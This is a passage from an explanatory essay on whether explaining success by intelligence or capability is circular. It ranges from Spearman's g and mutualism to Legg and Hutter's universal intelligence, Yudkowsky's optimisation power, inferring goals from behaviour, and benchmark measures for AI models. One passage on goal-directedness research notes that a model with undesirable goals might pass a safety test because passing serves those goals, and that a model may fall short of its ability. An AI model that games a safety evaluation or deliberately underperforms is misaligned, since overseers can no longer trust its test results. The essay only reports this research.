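Results like these help answer the charge of circularity because nobody defines intelligence by how quickly people compare two lines. They are weaker as evidence of a cause. Quick perception might raise test scores, or steady attention might improve both. In his rejoinder to Sternberg, Howe warned against inferring causes from correlations, and his warning also applies to the main evidence for general intelligence.

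### Why tests can agree without a common cause

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even in subjects as different as classics and music. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between every pair of tests the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a general factor, *g*. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) describes *g* in Spearman's theory as a stable trait that nobody can observe directly but that gives rise to test scores.

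In the simplest version, each score is partly *g* and partly an ability specific to that test. A test's loading is a number for how closely it tracks *g*, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have pairwise correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

So if *g* exists, the tests will correlate. But the correlations support *g* only to the extent that they would be less likely without it, and Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson used dice to argue that tests could correlate without *g*. A small version of his idea uses three red dice, three white and three blue. Each imaginary pupil rolls all nine. The score on test X is the total of the red and white dice, Y is the total of the white and blue, and Z is the total of the blue and red. Any two tests share three of their six dice, so over many pupils each pair has a correlation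 of 0.5. Spearman's model fits this exactly if each test has a loading of about 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Yet no die counts towards all three tests, so nothing in the game corresponds to *g*.

Three tests provide only a weak check of Spearman's model. *A Gaggle of g's* recounts Thomson's own experiments, in which he tried to show that overlapping causes could reproduce the more detailed pattern that Spearman attributed to *g*. Thomson concluded that *g* was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". In his view, each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, and tests correlate when their samples overlap.

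His theory has problems too. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards ought to use many of the same elements, yet scores on the two tasks often correlate only modestly. Some tasks that seem unrelated correlate strongly.

The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different rival in 2006, the mutualism model, in which skills help each other to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow harder arguments, and following harder arguments teaches the child new words. With two skills, x₁ and x₂, the levels at which growth stops are:

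$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2 \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$$

K₁ and K₂ are the levels each skill would reach on its own, and m is how much each skill helps the other. If m is 0.3, a child whose two K's are both 10 ends up at 14.3 in both skills. A child with the same K for reasoning but a K of 14 for vocabulary reaches 18.7 in vocabulary and also 15.6 in reasoning, because the larger vocabulary helped reasoning.

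Suppose the two K's are uncorrelated across children and have equal variance. The correlation between the finished skills is then 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.55 when m = 0.3. Someone who tested these children only once they were adults might attribute the correlation to *g*, even though the two skills had nothing in common at the start.

All three theories predict positive correlations, so the positive manifold can't be used to choose between them. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas and colleagues allow that all three might be partly right, and complain that a century of research on *g* has produced no agreement about its origin or how it works in the brain. Evidence about how abilities change would be more useful for telling the theories apart. If mutualism is right, teaching vocabulary alone should gradually improve reasoning, whereas on the simplest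 *g* theory, lessons that raised only the special ability for vocabulary would not change reasoning.

Van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom also use the mutualism model to defend Boring in *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014). They argue that if the model is correct, *g* is an index, like a share index, which rises because share prices rise and does not cause them to rise. In that case an IQ score would be only a weighted total of answers, searching for the genes or the brain region behind *g* would be useless, and researchers should choose between totals mainly by how well they predict.

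If they are right, nobody passes an intelligence test because of a high IQ, any more than a company's shares rise because of an index that includes them. The score can still be an excellent guide to who will do well in a training course. Particular skills, and how they developed, explain both the score and the course result.

### Valuable resources

The business scholar Jay Barney argued in 1991 that a company can gain a competitive advantage if it has resources that are both valuable and rare, and can keep the advantage if rivals can't copy or replace them. Ten years later, Richard Priem and John Butler objected that the first part of this argument was true by definition. Barney defined a resource as valuable if it lets a company carry out strategies that make it more efficient or effective, and he defined a company as having a competitive advantage if it is carrying out a value-creating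 strategy that its competitors are not. Substituting these definitions turns the first part of his argument into the claim that companies able to create value in ways that few others can are able to create value in ways that others don't.

Barney accepted that one could rewrite his theory like this, but replied that the same was true of almost any theory in the field. He cared whether researchers could measure at least some of the theory's terms separately and so derive claims that might be false. Suppose a shipping company owns the only deep berth in a port. An analyst can measure the berth's depth, look up the size of the ships now on order, and forecast that the company's profits will rise when those ships arrive. If she calls the berth valuable only after seeing the profits, its value does not explain them.

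Priem and Butler answered that if analysts have to judge a resource's value from facts outside the theory, such as what ships are on order, then the theory doesn't tell managers which resources are valuable, which is what they want to know. Barney's reply shows that his theory need not be circular, but not that it explains much. In the port example, the depth of the water and the size of the ships provide most of the explanation, as the birds and the bark did in the moth example.

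### Success averaged over every environment

AI researchers have a much more ambitious definition by success. According to *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, collected seventy-one definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. He and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned the sentence into a formula:

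$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

- π is the agent, which for this purpose is just a rule that picks an action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance.
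- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence, the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

A toy case with only two environments shows how the sum works. In both, the agent has a left button and a right button, and a lamp flashes on one side at random before each of 100 presses. A correct press earns 0.01. In the first environment the left button is always correct, and the lamp means nothing. Its complexity is 2 bits, so its weight is ¼. In the second, the correct button is the one on the side of the flash. Its complexity is 4 bits, so its weight is 1/16. (Real environments would need far longer programs.)

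| Agent | V, left always correct | V, lamp shows the answer | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.281 |
| Always follows the lamp | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.188 |
| Works out the rule as it goes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.294 |

The learner's Υ is 0.95 × ¼ + 0.90 × 1/16, or 0.294. It doesn't come first in either environment because it wastes a few presses finding out which one it is in, but it has the highest total.

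Suppose we see one outcome, a perfect score in the first environment. The agent that always presses left is certain to get one, while the learner usually won't. If we equated that score with intelligence, we would judge the first agent more intelligent, even though it never looks at the lamp. On Legg and Hutter's definition, a success is one result, partly due to chance, from one of the environments in the sum, and Υ also depends on what the agent would do in all the others. A few successes can therefore mislead, especially if somebody chose the environment because the agent was good at it.

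*Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* raises a problem with the one-sentence version. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve far more goals in far more places without becoming any more intelligent. It therefore proposes dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. The formula already largely avoids the problem because money is part of the environment, not the agent's rule, so a rich agent and a poor one that follow the same rule have the same Υ. But the formula ignores how much computing an agent needs to pick its actions.

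Υ also doesn't depend on how the agent picks its actions. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, also want a definition that refers only to inputs and outputs, but they point out that for a small enough task, someone could store the best response to every possible input in a table. The table would have perfect skill but no other intelligence. They conclude, partly following the AI researcher François Chollet, that skill is not enough, and they add learning, knowledge and reasoning, including the ability to plan "in a timely manner". Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a table and a learner have the same Υ if they would act alike in every environment. However, such a table would be impossibly large, and a practical one would lack responses to some inputs.

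A more serious objection is that Υ depends on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Switching languages can change an environment's complexity by at most the fixed length of a translator between them, which hardly matters for many purposes. But complexity is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a change of 100 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

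The ranking of the toy agents changes easily with the choice of machine. If the machine gives the first environment 4 bits and the second 2, the agent that follows the lamp scores 0.281 and the one that always presses left scores 0.188, which reverses their earlier order. The learner still comes first, with 0.284. But if the machine gives the first environment 1 bit and the second 8, the agent that always presses left scores 0.502 and beats the learner, which scores 0.479.

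Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's Υ drastically. For any agent that a computer can run, however stupid it looks, there is a reference machine on which its Υ comes as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, can come close to the minimum if it is designed for one machine and scored on another. The proofs use peculiar machines, including one on which a very short program describes a world that permanently withholds all reward from any agent that departs from some favoured behaviour.

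Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence in this sense is entirely subjective. Even if nobody would choose such a strange machine, and sensible choices would agree on most of the agents anyone cares about, somebody still has to judge which machines are sensible. That judgement helps determine which successes count and how much, which the formula was supposed to settle. Psychologists make a similar judgement when they choose the items for an IQ test.

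### What a definition by success can explain

Explaining a success by intelligence is less empty the more the definition of intelligence covers beyond that success. Suppose the learner gets 90 of 100 presses right in the lamp environment. If "intelligent" means only that it got those 90 presses right, then "it scored 90 because it is intelligent" repeats the score. If "intelligent" means that the learner can be *expected* to score about 90 there, the explanation rules out a lucky run, as the propensity reply did for the twins.

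If "intelligence" also covers how the agent does in other environments, the explanation rules out more possibilities. An agent that always follows the lamp would also have scored 100 here, but only because that habit suits this environment. Good results elsewhere are evidence that the agent is not just following the lamp, and a reason to expect good results in an environment that nobody has tried. An average across environments explains the lamp score better if it leaves out the lamp environment, because otherwise the score is part of its own explanation. In the toy case, the lamp environment supplies 19 per cent of the learner's Υ, which is enough to matter.

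Averaging the scores cannot show what produced the successes. Suppose two agents have the same scores in both environments. One might be a program that tests guesses about the rule, and the other a table that someone filled in by hand for these two environments. In a third environment, where the correct button is the one opposite the flash, the program could work out the new rule, while the table would keep giving its old answers.

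## Can a system's goals and its ability both be read from the same behaviour?

In the lamp game, the rules fixed which presses earned a reward, so anyone watching could tell a success from a failure. Outside games and tests, people often have to guess what a system is trying to do. Suppose a general marches to a river and then turns back. He may have failed to cross it, or he may have succeeded in drawing the enemy away from the capital. An admirer who assumes the general wanted whatever happened will count every outcome as a success.

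If we assume that a system wanted whatever outcome it produced, even a lottery machine will seem highly intelligent. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky imagines someone claiming that the lottery "wanted" six particular numbers to win on 28 October 2008. If it did, it hit a tiny target at the first attempt. Yudkowsky was looking for a way to recognise intelligence by observation, without assuming beforehand that a thing has any goals. The observer then has to infer both the thing's goals and its ability to achieve them from the same behaviour.

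### Success measured in bits

Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to measure good aim in *Optimization* (2008), and he developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by the system's preferences. Then find the share of them that rank at least as high as the outcome the system got. Its optimisation power is:

$$\text{optimisation power in bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{share of outcomes at least as good}}$$

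A system that exerts 20 bits has hit a target that a random choice would hit about once in a million tries. Each further bit halves the size of the target.

We can't tell how well someone did without knowing what they wanted. For example, a courier with seven parcels can deliver them in 5,040 orders. Suppose she takes the fifth shortest route. If she wants the shortest, five routes, including hers, are at least as good, or one in 1,008, so she scores about 10 bits. If her company pays her by the mile and she wants the longest, 5,036 routes are at least as good, and she scores about a thousandth of a bit.

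Her score also depends on what would have happened without any steering, which here means a route drawn at random. Yudkowsky noticed that people usually start from a higher baseline and give no credit for solutions they find obvious. He thought this was one reason many of them said AI had made no progress. He also accepted that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

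Even an exact score would measure how rare a result is, not how hard it is to get. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared two tasks that each require a string of 10 million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can produce either string. In the other, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, yet writing the song takes much more intelligence.

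Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the short program at once. Someone who could only try strings at random would find it harder than the second task. That's true, but it means a high score can come from an easy pattern as well as from a clever search. He also granted that it is more natural to talk about optimisation when a system solves several problems, because with only one, stating the goal may take as many words as stating the result.

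### Thirty tosses of a coin

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a coin. Someone tosses it 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. How do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string?

Thirty coin tosses can produce 2³⁰ different strings, or about a billion. If the goal was this exact string, only one outcome in about a billion meets it, so the score is 30 bits. But a random-looking string has no description shorter than the list of its tosses. Stating the goal therefore also takes about 30 bits, and supposing that a mind aimed for the string explains nothing beyond what we put into the goal.

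Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Thirty tosses of a fair coin had a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of producing the string. A mind that could make any string come up would certainly have produced this one if it wanted it, but we had no reason to expect it to want this string more than any other, so the chance that it would was also 1 in 2³⁰. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the tosses are not evidence for or against such a mind.

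Thirty heads in a row would be different, because "all heads" is much shorter to state than most strings of 30 tosses. If stating it takes 10 bits, subtracting them from the score of 30 bits leaves 20, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about a million to one against the fair coin.

But the ratio favours any explanation that predicts heads, and a two-headed coin predicts them as well as a mind does. Yudkowsky cautioned that we needn't say the coin always *wants* to land heads when we can say it always lands heads. The second description is shorter and makes the same prediction. Swapping in an ordinary coin could test whether the original coin was responsible. If the heads continue, something else is producing them. Yudkowsky thought explanations by goals work best in cases like the drive to the airport.

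A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out another problem with treating bits as evidence. The score counts every outcome at least as good as the actual one, whereas Bayes' rule uses the probability of the actual outcome under each hypothesis. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see a result worth 10. Chance would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 tries, but the optimiser would never produce one so poor, so the result is evidence against the optimiser. Similarly, a slightly better than average chess game is a poor reason to suspect that Kasparov played it.

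### Charging for the goal

Yudkowsky drew a general rule from the coin example. If we don't know whether a system has goals, we must use some of the evidence to infer that it is an optimiser, some to infer its goal, and some to infer its power. Those three beliefs gain support only from what they explain, or better still predict, beyond the evidence used to infer them. He called this surplus an "epistemic profit".

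Suppose a man leaves his office every evening and walks to one of eight bars. Recording which one he chose takes 3 bits an evening. A neighbour who sees him enter the Red Lion night after night might instead record that he is heading somewhere on purpose (say 4 bits), that the place is the Red Lion (3 bits), and that he always gets there (say 3 bits). This description takes 10 bits in total, however many evenings it covers.

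| Evenings at the Red Lion | Bits to list each visit | Bits to state the goal and his reliability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

After one evening, the neighbour has only a story about what the man wants. After ten, that story takes fewer bits to state than a list of the man's choices, and it can be used to predict the eleventh. If the man had gone to a different bar each night in no particular order, the neighbour could still say that he wanted exactly that sequence. But describing that goal would take another 3 bits every evening, so the description would never be shorter than the list.

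The general's admirer infers what the general wanted from the campaign, then credits him with the full improbability of getting it. He does this without adjusting for the fact that he inferred the goal from the same campaign.

Robin Hanson, an economist who argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, commented on *Optimization* that we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences unless we narrow down the preferences a thing might have. He added that this seemed to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky answered that most things we call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than the gaps between our observations of them, and that things of the same kind, such as people, often want similar things. Another commenter was less comfortable, saying that we know roughly what people want because we are people, but would have to justify any such assumption about an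 alien or an AI.

Sometimes we can recognise good work without knowing its final purpose. Yudkowsky imagined finding alien machinery in space with cables that carry large currents without resistance and stay flexible at high temperatures. The cables carry electricity so well that we could infer they were optimised for it without knowing what the aliens used it for. This works because moving power efficiently is useful for many goals, but the same reasoning wouldn't help with a sculpture.

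### Wanting the opposite and getting it wrong

We can be unsure what something's goals are even when it plainly has them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only a very unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls rather than folding.

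Alice may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely hand. Her choice is sensible in either case given what she believes, even though the two goals are opposites.

The problem gets worse if Alice might not be sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function R, which says how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. A good planner picks actions that lead to high reward, and a bad one makes mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Now define the reversed planner, −p, as the one that treats every reward as its negative. Giving it the opposite reward reverses the sign twice:

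$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

For Alice's call, with made-up rewards, the possibilities include these:

| Reward for calling | Reward for folding | How Alice chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Takes the higher reward | Calls |
| −1 | +1 | Takes the lower reward | Calls |
| 0 | 0 | Calls whatever the reward | Calls |

The first Alice is perfectly rational, the second gets everything backwards, and the third has no preferences at all.

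Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not rule out the backwards Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by program length, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. A short instruction that reverses both Alice's goals and how she pursues them turns the first description into the second, so the two programs have almost the same length.

Some of the simplest descriptions are also the silliest. One gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, which makes it a flawless success. Another swaps the two rewards, which makes it a total failure. The general's admirer has adopted the first description, but an enemy could adopt the second, and the general's behaviour would support both equally.

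Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a description most people would find reasonable is probably longer than these, because it would have to include the size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the description would have to include that difference too. They acknowledge that this part of their argument is informal. The result about reversal is firmer, though it assumes a programming language in which reversing a planner and a reward takes few instructions.

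The rational Alice and the backwards one do the same thing in every situation, so both descriptions give the same forecast of her behaviour. Yudkowsky's accounting rule therefore gives them the same profit. But the two descriptions disagree completely about her ability. They also disagree about how to help her, since a friend who picked the wrong one would try to give her what she least wanted.

Yudkowsky's measure avoids the tie because it treats a powerful mind as one that steers towards what it prefers. That is a sensible assumption about people, but watching them can't establish it, because every action also fits the opposite assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. They think people must share some of them, since we constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree.

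### Fixing the goal some other way

Watching the agent in more situations helps only if we already assume something about how rational it is. If we assume Alice is sensible, we can wait for a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she is sure to lose, she doesn't want the money. Without that assumption, the backwards Alice still fits her behaviour, even though Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know what she would do in every situation.

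They suggest looking at how Alice decides. One version of her might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is above 50%. Another might estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it is below 50%. Reading the program would tell us which version we had, provided that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really stood for that chance, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

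A simpler remedy is to limit the possible goals before watching the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg did this in *Agents and Devices* (2018), using a small computer world where a triangle moves one square at a time among walls and four coloured balloons. They used Bayes' rule to compare two kinds of description of the triangle's path. A "device" reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An "agent" heads for one of the four balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. They gave each kind a starting probability of ½.

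When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, Orseau and colleagues' method strongly favoured describing it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured describing it as an agent by more than 900 to 1. On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the fastest route took 36, and the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explained that the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there made up for the poor route. Their method can therefore identify the goal of a clumsy agent and use the same path to estimate how often the agent errs.

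The method can do so only because the researchers supplied the list of goals. If a triangle kept returning to an empty corner, the method could not identify it as an agent that wanted to be there. The researchers' assumptions also affected the result of a run in which the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description was more probable than the device description if it allowed the goal to change, and less probable if it didn't. When the triangle moved at random, neither description fitted well, but the method still gave the device description a probability of 92% because it compared only those two.

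They also discussed cases that would be hard to settle with any list. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as a device that turns on the heating below a set temperature and as an agent that wants the room to stay near that temperature. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead is purely reactive, but it is much easier to describe as an agent. A mechanical description would need a huge set of numbers, while saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words.

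Later researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from a known goal, such as getting some cheese, and compares the system's behaviour with predictions for agents pursuing that goal at every level of competence. The measure is meant to capture how unlikely it is that the system did as well as it did by accident. But a system that avoided the cheese every time would not be doing that by accident either. The paper raises the possibility of giving such behaviour a negative score, which would distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it. The score still wouldn't distinguish a system that is trying to avoid the cheese from one that is trying to get it but always does the opposite of what would work.

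Even when we know in advance what a system's goal is supposed to be, the system may not have adopted it. The rules of chess define winning, but a player who has taken a bribe may be trying to lose, and his results then understate his ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has. If a model's skill at the separate parts of a task implies that it could finish 80% of such tasks, but it finishes 60%, the paper attributes the shortfall to weak goal-directedness, not to weakness in those skills. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell short of full goal-directedness, though those models are now well over a year old. A shortfall might also mean that a model lacks the separate skill of putting the parts together.

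A system with undesirable goals might also pass a safety test because passing serves those goals, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns. The paper therefore tests a model in altered environments and on tasks with several goals, and also examines the information inside it. This is close to reading Alice's program and has the same weakness, because researchers still have to establish that a pattern inside the model stands for a goal or a plan.

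### Wealth, power and the cost of success

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, reaching one of the few outcomes that satisfy it doesn't necessarily require intelligence. Hanson objected to Yudkowsky that wealth and power also let people achieve goals that looked unlikely beforehand. For example, very few arrangements of stone and mud are palaces, but a king who wants a palace in a swamp can use his wealth and power to get one.

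Another commenter answered that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys an iPhone instead of designing one. This is partly right, since somebody clever did design the palace, but it makes the palace evidence of the architect's intelligence and little evidence of the king's.

Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across many fields, not as optimisation power in any one field. He suggested dividing a system's power by the resources it used, as *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* also suggests. Without that adjustment, natural selection would look brilliant because it produced butterflies. But it took billions of years and an enormous number of failed experiments, and he thought human engineers with the same time and as many trials would do vastly better. Another commenter pointed out that if trials use no resources, the best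 method is usually to try everything.

Hanson thought that simply dividing optimisation power by resources made little sense, and a short calculation supports him. Someone who tries a million options at random and keeps the best will get about 20 bits of optimisation power. With a trillion tries, they will get about 40. The bits double while the tries increase a millionfold, so the score per try falls by a factor of 500,000, even though the method is no less intelligent.

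He proposed using what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. For a general, the output might be towns captured, and the inputs might include men, guns and food. One could then estimate the effect of changing only the commander.

Yudkowsky agreed that dividing by resources was "very naive" and called it handwaving, but he doubted that production functions would solve his problem. Economists can add up different inputs because markets price them, but he wanted to judge a mind without first trusting somebody else's valuation. Suppose a computer program would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory. Memory may be worth twice as much to it, or the program may be half as good at using processing as it is at using memory. An outsider who doesn't know what the resources are worth can't tell which explanation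 is right.

He conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Such an ordering could compare two generals who fought the same enemy with equal armies. If one general instead took three towns with ten thousand men and the other took five with thirty thousand, the ordering would not rank them.

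## Which tests show whether a claim of capability is circular?

Two generals are hard to compare because each fights with his own army against his own enemy. AI models are easier to compare because developers can give many of them the same tasks as often as they like. Most claims that an AI model is capable start from its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Five tests can help a reader find out whether such a claim adds anything to the score. They don't require an agreed definition of intelligence, and a claim can pass all five and still be false.

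### State the capability without naming the outcome

Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems in a programming benchmark. If its developer says it did so because it is good at that benchmark, the explanation repeats the score. If the developer says the model can find and fix faults in software it has never seen, the claim covers many programs outside the benchmark, and the model's failures on those could prove it wrong. XiXiDu's exercise was to delete the word "intelligence" from a claim. To test for circularity here, we can delete the outcome instead and see whether any claim about the model is left.

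Harding and Sharadin propose, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". To show why success alone doesn't establish a capability, they describe a man called Kevin who sorts a collection of vases into real Ming and forgeries without a mistake. He may be an expert, but he may also have memorised the labels when he saw these vases before, picked out the most worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries, or simply guessed. His record would be perfect in every case, but he can tell a forgery from a Ming vase only if he is an expert.

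Under their full definition, a model is capable of X if there are some conditions, such as a way of wording the question, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it is trying to do X. It counts as trying if aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. They don't assume that a model has intentions. For example, one can check whether a model is trying to add by changing the question. The answer should change if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but stay the same if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

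This check exposes answers that are right by coincidence. Suppose the user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it will also answer 57 when asked for 24 + 34. Harding and Sharadin give the real case of BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. By that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" would follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge". When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT did much worse.

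Harding and Sharadin define capability without reference to benchmarks. Most capabilities people care about have no benchmark, and some, such as writing beautiful poetry or making a new scientific discovery, may never have a good one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also does not identify a capability with a benchmark's name, and it treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer. But it defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items. Such a pattern can explain one success as typical of the model, as a propensity can, but it doesn't explain why the model has the pattern.

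Checking for trying relies on harmless rewordings of the input, which don't exist for some tasks. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input changes the right answer. The check also can't distinguish between two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. For example, two-digit addition covers only 8,100 sums, so a model that had memorised them all would pass. Harding and Sharadin accept a similar result for Kevin, who could fairly claim the skill if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence.

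A harder case is a model whose training has made it refuse to write hate speech, however anyone asks. Most people would say such a model can't write it, yet it may be true that it would succeed if it tried.

### Check outcomes that played no part in the judgement

Suppose 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one of them will. If that person tosses coins for ten new questions, we should expect a score of five. The new score is a held-out outcome, meaning it played no part in judging the person capable.

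A retest can confirm ability as well as expose luck. If ten of the 1,000 guessers were replaced with experts who have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, about 3.5 experts and one guesser would score ten out of ten on average. Someone with a perfect score would therefore have about a 78% chance of being an expert, and perfect scorers should average 8.1 on the retest. That is lower than their first score because some of their success was luck, but much higher than the five expected from guessing.

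Judging the coin-tosser by the first ten questions is the same mistake as circular analysis of brain scans. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, call an analysis circular if its data were selected for showing the effect of interest or a related effect. The five researchers disagreed about how much harm this does. Edward Vul guessed that a third to a half of published functional MRI studies contained slight distortions, but thought extreme cases were uncommon. Thomas Nichols pointed out that the bias shrinks towards zero as the real effect grows relative to the noise. Similarly, someone who scores ten because she knows every answer will score ten again.

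They also differed over what makes two sets of data independent. Nichols warned that two halves of one person's scans share whatever is peculiar to that person. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte added that nobody wants total independence, because then no real effect would appear in both sets. The second set needs new noise but the same underlying effect. Testing an AI model on new questions by the same writers removes the luck of the first test but keeps any quirk in how they write questions. The results can support a claim about that kind of question, but a claim about programming in general needs programs from other sources.

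Selection can also make a group seem to improve when nothing has changed it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a manipulation that has no overall effect on a population of neurons. When the researchers divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand, the quiet ones seem to have become more active. Similarly, about one of the 1,000 coin-tossers will score zero and should score five on the retest. A tutor who gave that person a lesson between the two tests could take credit for the improvement.

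People can do this without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between looking at their data and running "preliminary" analyses, until they lose track of which came first. An AI developer who tries fifty ways of wording a benchmark's questions and reports the best score makes the same mistake.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) looks circular at first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes it from scores on 41 benchmarks, so "it scored well because its ECI is high" may seem to explain scores by scores. The method resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how it places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. In its simplest form, the relation is:

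$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 140 and benchmark B a difficulty of 160, both with a steepness of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on A gets a capability index of 150, and the formula forecasts a score of 27% on B.

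A score of 60% on B would be evidence that the two benchmarks measure different things. Like a chess rating, the index has empirical content to the extent that it predicts results that weren't used to compute it. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number, and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the index to IQ. The step size depends on the statistical model, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160. The essay also describes the underlying trait as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks. Even an index that perfectly predicts scores on new benchmarks may be a poor guide to work that nobody can turn into a benchmark.

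### Look for rival causes

A retest removes luck, but it won't reveal that a general wins because he has a spy, since the spy helps him in the next battle too. Someone has to suspect a spy and check for one.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had topped the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a score of 99.9%. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, not just on how many games the player solves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for Astra, 99.9% and 62.7%.

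The main difference was the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had written for that purpose. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the record when it grew long.

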